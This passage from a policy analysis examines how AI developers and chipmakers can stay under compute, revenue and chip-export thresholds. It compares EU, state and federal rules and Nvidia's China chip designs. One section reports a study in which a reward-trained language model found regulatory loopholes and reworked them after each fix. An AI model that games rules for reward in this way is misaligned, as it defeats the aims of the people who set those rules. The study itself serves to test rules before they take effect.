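Since July 2025, the European guidelines have closed part of this gap. If a developer builds an existing model's parameters into a new one, the compute used to produce those parameters counts toward the new model's total, but the technique itself still saves compute.

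Pistillo and Villalobos would offset such savings by lowering the thresholds. The US threshold would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 for models that reuse others, and to 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^25 for expanded models. But regulators would need to know how a developer trained each model to tell which threshold applied. And because distillation is common, the 10^25 threshold would soon apply to a large share of new models, including many that cut compute by much less than a factor of ten.

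### Using more computing for each answer

A developer can make up for a smaller training run by using more computing for inference (running the trained model), for example by having the model produce many answers and choosing the best one. None of the four laws counts the computing used to answer users toward a model's training total.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. Beyond that, most abilities stop improving. Mathematics and coding are exceptions, where 100,000 to a million times more compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. These estimates come from a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and David Atkinson, and the newer paper plots two experiments that support them. Generating ten times as many answers to mathematics problems helped about as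 much as using five times the training compute, while a thousandfold increase on coding problems helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute.

Using more computing per request to make up for less training can be very expensive. If a company answers 10 million requests a day at a tenth of a cent each, its daily bill is $10,000. Using 1,000 times more computing for each request would raise the bill to $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that the cost may keep developers from deliberately using this gap in the threshold. But cost matters less to someone with a few valuable requests, such as an attacker looking for one serious flaw in a piece of software, who could make a thousand attempts at $1 each for $1,000.

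OpenAI's o1 was once the main example of a model built to use more inference, but reasoning at length has since become an ordinary feature of leading models. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that the EU's threshold might miss the real source of these models' abilities unless officials stretched the meaning of "cumulative" training compute quite far. Software around a model can also improve its performance without more training compute. Epoch AI found that o3 did much better with access to tools than without it.

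Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to convert extra inference into its equivalent in training and add it to the total. Transformer's 2024 piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also suggested that laws could take inference into account. But customers often decide how long a model works on a request after it has been released. If inference counted, a developer could no longer tell before training whether the law would cover a model, and that predictability was one of the main reasons for using a bright line.

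### Which operations count?

In all these cases, the result depends on what the developer has to count. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a well-known example of a narrow count when it reported that its model DeepSeek-V3 had cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that V3 had learned from a stronger DeepSeek model, R1, and that the figure left out the cost of training R1. DeepSeek was not avoiding a law, but if a law allowed the same method for compute, a developer could use much of its compute to train a teacher model and report only the compute used to train the student.

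Casper and colleagues propose seven principles to prevent this. The most important is to count everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models, data preparation and versions it later discards. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society. They would also exempt resources that others have made freely available, because the history of those resources is often impossible to trace. Developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to submit itemized reports that auditors could check. The other two principles are to update thresholds regularly and to set separate triggers for cost and compute, because a developer can swap one for the other. For example, generating text with a model instead of paying people to write it lowers the cost but uses much more compute.

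The table compares their first three principles with the European guidelines and California's law.

| Activity | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues | California SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating private training data, including samples later discarded | Counts | Counts | Not specified |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Counts | Not specified |
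| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Counts | Not specified |
| Testing a model for dangers | Does not count | Does not count if it only reduces risk | Not specified |

Under the European guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some large exceptions. A provider must count the compute a teacher model uses to generate private training data, but not the far larger amount used to train the teacher. The Commission therefore allows the omission that Casper and colleagues criticized in DeepSeek's figure.

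It also leaves out compute used to generate publicly accessible data, since developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. A provider could use this exception by generating data, publishing it and then training on it, but it would have to share the data with its competitors, which limits the appeal. A developer could similarly release a half-finished model and then resume work on it. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could count anything the same developer had released within, say, the previous six months.

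The European rules are stricter when one company keeps training its own model. The Commission treats all the later training as part of the same model, so its compute is added to the total. An unrelated company that trains the model further becomes responsible for the modified model only if it makes a significant change, which the Commission roughly defines as using more than one-third of the original compute. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 2 × 10^25, so a second company that adds 5 × 10^25 takes on the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk.

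The one-third test leaves a small gap just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a second, acting independently, adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but neither company triggers a test, because the first stayed below 10^25 and the second added less than a third of the original amount. This can happen only if the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission can still designate the model because of its capabilities.

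All these maneuvers are legal, but concealing part of a training run that the rules require a developer to count would be a violation.

### Avoidance and drift

Capable models can also end up below a threshold without anyone trying to avoid it, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same level of capability as methods improve. This process can be called drift. Heim and Koessler see it as natural progress, not circumvention, and think regulators should respond by reconsidering the threshold.

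Suppose improvements halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. Matching a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 1.5 × 10^26 in 2027 and 7.5 × 10^25 in 2028. By then, a company could build an equally dangerous model and have no duties under the state laws, even if it wasn't trying to avoid them.

Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued that compute is an unusually poor basis for a threshold because it is a cost, which companies want to reduce even when no law gives them another reason to. American banking law imposes more duties on larger banks, but banks generally want to grow, so they still have a reason to cross the line. The essay's example was a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

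The argument is stronger for companies behind the frontier than for those at it. A leading developer that finds a way to train twice as efficiently can halve its compute, but it can also use the same amount and get a better model. If it stays at 9 × 10^25 operations while a rival uses the same methods with 5 × 10^26, it will probably fall behind. Heim and Koessler's point that a developer gives up capability by limiting its compute therefore still holds between competitors. But the laws are meant to address dangerous models, and a model that is weaker than its rivals can still be dangerous.

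An outside observer may not be able to distinguish avoidance from drift. Meta's smaller Llama 4 models would have made commercial sense without any threshold, so their size is no evidence of avoidance. A cluster of models just under 10^25 or 10^26, with few just above, would be better evidence. Tax researchers look for similar clusters around the incomes at which tax rates change.

Public data are too imprecise to show such a cluster. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it, sometimes from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model listed at 9 × 10^25 could easily have used 4 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which spans the American threshold.

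The available counts do show that many developers keep crossing the lines.

| Date | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (American states) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | About 20 | None known |
| About mid-2025 | 33, and 22 more that might be | 2 with estimates above the line: Grok-3 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4 |
| Start of 2027 (projected) | No projection | About 30 |
| End of 2028 (projected) | 103–306 | No projection |
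| 2030 (projected) | No projection | More than 200 |

Pistillo and Villalobos reported the figures for 2024, and Epoch AI's list supplies those for 2025. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data above 10^26. Epoch AI also produced the projections for that threshold, including those in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). They cover only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or among the best of their time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a separate forecast, gives the range for 2028.

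Judging by these numbers, the largest developers do not seem to have been limiting their models to stay outside the law. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so xAI would have had to cut its compute by almost four-fifths to get under 10^26. Most of the duties in the state laws are to publish documents and report incidents, which costs little compared with a training run of that size. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that even a run of 10^26 operations costs around $100 million. A smaller company whose next model would land slightly above the threshold has more reason to stay under it, because it would only have to cut a little compute and the paperwork would take up a larger share of its budget.

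Drift happens below the threshold, so counting the models above it can't measure drift. Researchers would have to test models just under the threshold every year and compare them with the models that were above it when the law passed.

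## Have companies already designed around numerical lines in AI policy?

Yes, but the clear cases involve export controls on chips, not AI safety laws. Since 2022 the United States has used numerical limits to decide which AI chips companies can sell to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, has designed at least three products to fit under the limits, and the government tightened its rules after each round of designs.

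### Slower links: the A800 and H800

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department office that controls exports, began requiring licenses to send advanced AI chips to China, and said it would normally refuse them. A chip needed a license only if it reached two limits at once:

- **Processing score of 4,800.** The score is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800.
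- **Link speed of 600 gigabytes a second.** This is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, not counting memory. It matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results.

Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a link speed of 400. The following year it did the same with its newer H100. The Chinese version, the H800, kept the H100's score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but had a link speed of 400 instead of 900.

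The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could stay under either one. It reduced the link speed and kept the processing power. Slower links make training harder, but engineers can partly work around them. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips, called H800s.

The state AI laws' joint test of compute and revenue leaves large developers a similar choice.

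### Less processing, more memory: the H20

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link speed test, so data center chips with a processing score of 4,800 or more needed a license regardless of link speed. The A800 and H800 both exceeded that score.

The bureau also expected companies to sell customers a larger number of smaller chips. To prevent this, it added a limit on performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Export Compliance Daily quotes an administration official as saying the two measures together set a "bright line restriction".

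Suppose Nvidia divided an H100, which scores about 15,800 on 814 square millimeters of silicon, into four smaller chips. Each would score about 3,950, which is under 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at about 19. The new rule covered any data center chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all four would still need a license. (Ten pieces would each score under 1,600 and escape, but linking so many small chips together wastes time and power.)

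The bureau created a lower tier for somewhat weaker data center chips. Exporters could sell these to China if they notified the bureau first and it did not object. A chip fell into this tier if it had a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a score of 2,368, 1.3 percent below the 2,400 line, and a density of about 2.9, a little under the 3.2 line. It therefore avoided even the notification tier. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had developed the chip to comply with the rules.

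The table compares the limits with the chips' specifications. The scores are calculated from the manufacturers' published speeds, and the H20's density is calculated on the assumption that it has the same area as the H100. The last two rows concern a 2026 rule described below.

| Rule | Limit | Chip | Chip's figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | License needed at a score of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 GB/s | A800 | Score 4,992; link speed 400 GB/s |
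| October 2022 | Same | H800 | Score about 15,800; link speed 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | License or notification needed at a score of 4,800; at 2,400 with density 1.6; or at 1,600 with density 3.2 | H20 | Score 2,368; density about 2.9 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review if score is under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s | H200 | Score 15,832; memory bandwidth 4,800 GB/s |
| January 2026 | Same | AMD MI325X | Score 20,800; memory bandwidth 6,000 GB/s |

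The 2023 rule reduced the chip performance available to Nvidia's customers much more than the 2022 rule had. The H20's processing score was 15 percent of the H800's, which made it far weaker for training.

But a chip's usefulness also depends on features that the 2023 rule did not restrict, and Nvidia could improve those. It raised the link speed back to 900 gigabytes a second and gave the H20 a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads from its own memory) of 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100.

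Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is answering requests, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each new token. For a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, that means reading 70 gigabytes per token. Serving one user at a time, an H100 could therefore produce at most 48 tokens a second and an H20 at most 57. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because processing speed then matters more. Still, the H20 was better than the H100 at some of the work that reasoning models depend on, even though the rules had made it much worse at training.

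### From fixed limits to licensing decisions

The government then targeted chip features it had previously left unrestricted. Nvidia said in a filing that on April 9, 2025, officials had imposed a license requirement on the H20 and any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that officials were concerned about the H20's use in supercomputers, and that the restriction also applied to AMD's MI308.

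Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended that month, and a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. Designing a chip to fit the rule had been very profitable until the rule changed.

About three months after the new restriction, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The legal status of the same chip had changed twice in four months.

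President Trump went further on December 8, 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD the MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to an article on JD Supra, a legal news site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. The bureau would now consider applications for such chips case by case; it had previously presumed it would refuse them.

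This time the government set the limits to fit existing chips. The MI325X has a processing score of 20,800, one percent below the new limit of 21,000, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the AI infrastructure company Introl. A manufacturer can't qualify by designing a new chip with a score of 20,900, because the policy applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule.

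Exporters must also explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers.

Case-by-case review makes designing a chip around the numbers less useful, since meeting them no longer guarantees a sale. It also makes the outcome depend on what officials want. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

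In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China was also restricting imports, so this is not good evidence that American reviewers were strict. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August and noted that most of the chips each company was allowed to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

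A Chinese company can also rent a chip's computing power without moving the chip. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that Chinese firms were using data centers abroad, and it restricted sales to Chinese-owned companies wherever they were, but Chinese firms could still rent from data centers with other owners. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this in November, four years after the first limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing to firms with headquarters in China.

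### Owning just under half

Other export rules depend on who the buyer is. The United States keeps lists of foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods, but a listed company could often avoid this restriction by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together own a stake of at least 50 percent.

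The new line gives owners a reason to hold slightly less than half. Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of a firm that buys chips. If it sells 11 percent to a friendly investor, it keeps 49 percent and may still choose the managers, but the ownership test no longer applies. The British companies that McBarnet and Whelan studied could hold exactly half, but under this rule they would have had to hold slightly less. The bureau anticipated this and told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign that called for further checks.

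There has been little time to see how owners respond, because the rule was in force for only about six weeks before the bureau suspended it on November 10, 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to the US-China trade truce, so the delay does not mean that officials found a problem with the 50 percent line. The state AI laws define affiliates by control, not by a percentage.

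### Can a language model find the loopholes?

Nvidia had chip designers and export lawyers to help it fit the rules. If AI can do some of this work cheaply, smaller companies may be able to do the same. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained only to get a high score would find legal loopholes.

The researchers built 72 simulated settings, each with rules and a way of scoring results. Thirty-two came from real regulations with loopholes that the authorities had later closed or restricted. The researchers removed those fixes from the rules and kept them as an answer key. In one setting, a traveler earned points for reaching a destination cheaply. The removed fixes included a ban on "hidden-city" tickets, where a passenger buys a cheaper ticket for a longer trip and gets off at the stopover.

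Each round of the experiment had four steps:

1. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring system and wrote several plans. Nobody asked it to look for loopholes.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out the consequences and calculated a score.
3. Training rewarded high-scoring plans and gave nothing to plans that broke any of the fixes added so far.
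4. The system wrote a new fix for each loophole that had worked, and added it to the rules for the next round.

On average, the model's plans exploited 61 percent of the gaps that the real fixes had closed. That is high for a fairly small model, but training added only seven percentage points. When the researchers sampled the same number of plans from the untrained model, those plans exploited 54 percent.

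In five settings, the researchers ran 100 rounds instead of 10. The best scores came early, but the model kept finding loopholes. Its later plans often reused an earlier trick, adjusted to comply with the wording of the latest fix.

The model may have recalled the loopholes from its original training data, which could have included the news reports, forums and policy documents where the researchers found them. The other 40 settings help address this problem because they used invented rules, half of them set in fictional worlds. The trained model found about 52 percent of the planted loopholes in both groups. But repeated sampling from the untrained model found 61 percent in the fictional worlds, so training on those settings had no advantage there. Still, the best version trained only on the real regulations beat direct training on the invented ones by more than 15 percentage points, which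 suggests that it had learned something general.

A simulation like this can show that a model can propose loopholes people have used before, and that it often finds a similar one when a loophole is closed, but not that a company would act on the proposals or that they would survive in court. The simulated settings had fixed actions and immediate scores, with no judge who might consider a rule's purpose and no executives worried about their reputation. Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage. They also suggest using the method to test rules before they take effect, with human experts checking what the model finds.

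### Has any developer done this with an AI safety law?

No developer is publicly known to have kept a training run below a compute threshold, or its revenue below a cutoff, to avoid an AI safety law, but the record is very short. By early December 2026, the EU's duties had applied for 16 months, and the Commission had been able to enforce them for four. California's law had applied for 11 months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. In campaign finance, sponsors of election ads had the magic words test for 20 years before they used it heavily in 1996.

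Nvidia, by contrast, took about a month to offer the A800, but it stood to lose billions of dollars in sales. A developer covered by a state AI law mostly faces paperwork and reporting, so it would not be surprising if developers responded slowly or not at all.

A developer's response would also be much harder to see than Nvidia's. Nvidia had to tell customers what its chips could do, and anyone could compare those figures with the published limits. The state laws do not require a developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to disclose that number, and the number alone would not show why it stopped. Proof of intent would probably have to come from internal documents or a whistleblower. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that no developer has done this.

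## Which developers do revenue and spending cutoffs miss?

A developer can avoid most of the duties in the state AI laws without cutting its training compute, because the heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easier to check than compute because companies already keep accounts. But a revenue cutoff can miss a developer that builds a dangerous model before it sells anything.

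### What the $500 million test measures

The revenue test in AGORA's text of SB 53 combines the gross revenue of a developer and all its affiliates for the preceding calendar year. Gross revenue is income before costs, so a company that takes in $600 million and loses $2 billion meets the cutoff. The revenue can come from any business, so a supermarket chain with $20 billion in grocery sales would become a large frontier developer as soon as it started training a model above the compute threshold.

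About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, according to a count cited in *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written while the bill was before the legislature. The essay predicts that nearly all of them will license a model from an existing developer and customize it, and suggests that this would leave them outside the law. The definition supports this reading, because it refers to computing power that "the person has used" to train the model.

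Neither California's law nor New York's defines gross revenue. Suppose a developer sells $600 million of access to its models through a cloud company, which keeps $120 million. Under ordinary accounting rules, the developer might report $600 million, which is above the cutoff, or $480 million, which is below it, depending on which company counts as the seller.

### From spending to revenue

California's cutoff started at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two days before the legislative session ended, lists the increase to $500 million among several changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Legislators also dropped a plan for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee said the amended bill put stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers while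 keeping basic reporting duties for every developer above the compute threshold.

New York's original RAISE Act covered developers whose computing costs exceeded $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million overall, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Hochul proposed replacing the act's entire text with that of California's law. Lapowsky pointed out in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act…* (2025) that major provisions would then no longer apply to developers that had built powerful models but did not yet have much revenue.

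The rewrite also removed a clause on models made by distillation, which the drafters had included to cover companies such as DeepSeek. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources said. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

Supporters of a revenue cutoff want to spare small firms the cost of compliance. *More on SB 53* accepts that there is a practical case for this, since expensive rules can protect established companies from new competitors. But it calls the exemption inconsistent with the bill's own purpose, because a model above 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". (The essay thinks the duties cost more than they are worth for companies of any size, so it isn't asking for wider coverage.)

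The essay also repeats a general objection economists make to cutoffs. If crossing a line brings many new costs at once, firms have a reason to stop growing just below it. The essay gives the example of France, where extra duties begin at 50 employees.

Suppose the duties of a large frontier developer cost $5 million a year. A customer offers a developer with $499 million in revenue a $2 million contract, of which $1 million would be profit. Accepting it would push the developer over the revenue cutoff and leave it $4 million worse off. The developer could turn the customer down, or put off the new duties for a year by asking to start work in January instead of December.

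This probably matters less for AI developers than for French manufacturers. A developer whose revenue is doubling every year would have to give up hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to save $5 million. The cutoff is more likely to affect when such a company signs a contract than how large it becomes.

### Three developers near the cutoff

Safe Superintelligence is the usual example of a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI system far more capable than people.

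Suppose a laboratory like this trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only in-house. The laboratory is a frontier developer in all three states, so it must report critical safety incidents. California also prohibits it from punishing employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because developers must do so only when they make a model available to others.

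The laboratory also escapes the duties of a large frontier developer. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or, in California, give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. In New York, it doesn't have to file a statement naming everyone who owns 5 percent or more of a private developer.

The most surprising exemption is from reporting on internal use. California and New York require large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Most of the danger from a laboratory that releases nothing comes from internal use, yet this laboratory owes no summaries because it does not count as large. Incident reports are a poor substitute, because three of the four kinds of incident count only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has caused damage. New York's original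 test would have covered this laboratory, whose training run cost about $300 million if 10^26 operations cost around $100 million, as Pistillo and Villalobos estimate.

A fast-growing company escapes the same duties for a shorter time. Suppose a developer has revenue of $200 million in 2026, passes $500 million for the year at the end of April 2027, and finishes 2027 with $3 billion. It doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 1, 2028, because that status depends on revenue in the preceding calendar year. In the eight months after it passes $500 million, it could release several frontier models without a safety framework or a summary of their risks. It would have to publish only basic facts about each one, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

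California and New York count affiliates' revenue, including a parent's, so a small laboratory owned by a large group can't escape their laws through its own low sales. If the laboratory has $5 million in sales and its parent has $20 billion, both amounts count toward the cutoff.

The answer changes if the group gives up control, for example by holding 30 percent of the shares and paying for the research but letting the founders run the laboratory. Only the laboratory's own $5 million then counts, so the laboratory has only the basic duties. A backer with 30 percent and a veto over major decisions would be a harder case, because neither law defines control. Under the text from the New York State Senate, regulators could also argue that the laboratory and its backer trained the model together, because the text defines a "person" to include a group "acting in concert".

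A group can also hire a laboratory instead of owning one. *More on SB 53* warns that cutoffs favor large buyers who outsource a regulated activity to smaller, exempt companies. If the group pays an independent laboratory $300 million to train a model, the laboratory's revenue rises but stays below the $500 million cutoff.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

A federal bill introduced on July 23, 2026, would replace the $500 million test. Its main sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes co-sponsor Scott Franklin as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

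The bill is still far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and it had not moved further by early September. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets up three tiers. The duties in the table come from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers listed above it.

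| Tier | Test | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | A model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new model, including risk assessments; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit; registration; reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
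| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The lowest tier has no revenue floor. The states also impose basic duties without one, but the federal version would require more. Every frontier developer would have to include risk assessments in its transparency reports, while California requires this only of large developers. The sponsors' summary also describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day without limiting them to large developers.

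The middle tier would reach the fast-growing company sooner. The bill's test covers the previous 36 months and is repeated on the first day of each month. Suppose the company began spending $100 million a month on AI development in July 2026. Its total would reach $1 billion at the end of April 2027, with revenue already well above $50 million. If the bill had been in force for long enough, the company would become a large frontier developer on May 1 and have 90 days, until July 30, to publish a framework. That deadline would fall five months before California's law began to apply to the company.

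The drafters also tried to stop developers from hiding spending in their accounts. A company that buys $1 billion of chips can usually spread the cost over several years, so its accounts might show an expense of only $200 million in the first year. The bill counts money "paid or incurred" however the company books it, so the whole $1 billion would count at once. But it counts only spending "attributable" to developing AI, so if the company uses the chips both to train models and to serve customers, someone has to decide how to divide the cost.

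The laboratory without revenue could spend $5 billion in three years and remain in the lowest tier, because both upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. The bill does narrow the gap a lot, since its revenue cutoff of $50 million over 36 months is only about $1.4 million a month, and any developer with a popular product would earn more. A laboratory with large savings might even reach that cutoff through interest, since $3 billion at 4 percent earns $120 million a year. Companies outside finance usually report interest separately from revenue, but the bill does not define gross revenue, so it is unclear whether interest would count.

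The bill would let the Commerce Department suspend any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer had no sales. But the outside verifiers who must refer such dangers to the department would assess only very large developers.

The bill would also free some developers from duties they have now. If the supermarket chain spent $400 million on a single frontier model and nothing else on AI, it would be a large frontier developer under the state laws. Under the bill it would have only the basic duties, because its spending would be below $1 billion. The summary says the bill would override the three state laws on these subjects, so the states could not require more of the chain.

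### A misplaced intermediary

The federal bill's definition of "affiliate" may contain a drafting mistake. California's definition covers companies that control one another "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The federal bill leaves out "directly or indirectly" and covers entities that control, are controlled by, or share a controller with another entity "through an intermediary".

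Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns a laboratory directly, which is the simplest case. Suppose the small laboratory spends $400 million a year on AI, or $1.2 billion over 36 months, and has $15 million in sales over the same period. If its parent owns it through a holding company, the parent's revenue counts and the laboratory is a large frontier developer. If the parent owns it directly, only the $15 million counts, and the laboratory stays in the lowest tier.

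Congress would have little reason to want this result, and a court might refuse to read the definition so literally. But if Congress copied California's wording before passing the bill, a developer could avoid years of argument over the definition.

### A test based on spending alone

The simplest way to cover a laboratory without sales is to drop the revenue test. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) does this in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law. The law would cover a developer that has started training a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

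This is close to New York's original test. At today's prices the spending condition excludes few developers, because a single run of 10^26 operations costs about as much as the cutoff. It would exclude more as computing gets cheaper. If the price of such a run fell to $25 million, a company could train three models a year and stay below the cutoff.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose making the developer, rather than the model, the main basis for regulation. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. It has no compute or revenue test.

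They argue that companies change more slowly than models do. In September 2024, the same month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved mainly through reasoning training rather than a much bigger training run. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Even a legislator who couldn't have predicted this could have named the companies likely to build the next leading model.

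They also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might have one model that is good at carrying out long tasks but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. Together they could be more dangerous than either alone. They compare this to banking law, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory.

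The state laws only partly follow this approach. A large frontier developer's safety framework must cover cybersecurity and internal governance, but it need only apply to the company's frontier models. A model like o1-mini could fall outside it even if the world's largest developer built the model.

The table shows how the heavier duties would apply to the developers described above, assuming each has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and spends most of its AI budget on training.

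| Developer | State laws | FRONTIER Act | ARI | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sales; spends $1.5 billion a year on AI | No | No, unless interest counts as revenue | Yes | Yes |
| Fast-growing company, in August 2027 | Not until January 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it planned its spending |
| Small laboratory directly owned by a large group; spends $400 million a year | Yes | No, if read literally | Yes | No, unless the group's other AI spending counts |
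| Same laboratory, with the group holding 30 percent and no control | No | No | Yes | No |

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to try to avoid their test by splitting research spending among several companies, but they say courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. For example, courts can use a doctrine called veil piercing to ignore the legal separation between a company and owners who have abused it. Labor law can treat businesses that are separate on paper as one employer, and banking regulators have their own tests of common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that such schemes would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier.

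That works well against sham companies but less well against real changes in ownership or contracts. An independent laboratory with a 30 percent investor isn't a sham. Being able to see what a company is doing isn't enough either. Nvidia openly sold the A800 to Chinese customers, and the sales were legal until the government changed the rule.

Their trigger is also less of a bright line than it appears. Spending counts toward the $1 billion if it has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model with broad abilities comparable to a typical person's. Officials would have to judge what a research program was for, much as the 1971 campaign law made officials judge whether money was spent "for the purpose of influencing" an election. But the few companies with billion-dollar budgets could afford lawyers, so the uncertainty would probably deter them from lawful activity less than similar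 uncertainty deterred small political groups.

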